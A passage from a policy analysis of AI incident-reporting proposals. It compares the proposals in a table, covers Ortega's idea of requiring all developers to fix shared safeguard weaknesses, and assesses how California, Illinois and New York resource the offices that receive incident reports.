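| Arnold and Llerena | Wide but vague | Flexible, with a simple notice first | Confidentiality, and anonymous reports in some cases | Needs new powers and outside auditors | Strong, including to exposed companies |
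| Sidhu and colleagues | Leaves near misses open | Depends on the law that adopts the template | Depends on the law that adopts the template | Standard answers save analysts' time | Makes reports comparable |

Ortega goes furthest on sharing. After finding the root cause of an incident, the agency could require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, not only the one that reported. If OpenAI's test environment had a weakness that other companies' environments shared, the agency could make those companies fix theirs too. Under NIS2, by contrast, a warning about an attack on one hospital may reach another, but the warning itself doesn't oblige anyone to act. The power to require fixes would be dangerous if the agency misunderstood the cause, because every leading developer would then install the same wrong fix.

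The recipient's capacity is therefore the most demanding part of nearly every proposal, and the states have given it uneven attention. California sends reports to its emergency services office, and Illinois sends them to its emergency management agency and Attorney General. New York is creating an office inside a financial regulator to receive them. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which is an advantage over the NIS1 authorities that could not match market salaries. But funding won't be enough if the office receives no reports. Under the current definition, New York could receive none in all of 2027, even if there are as many intrusions that year as in the summer of 2026.
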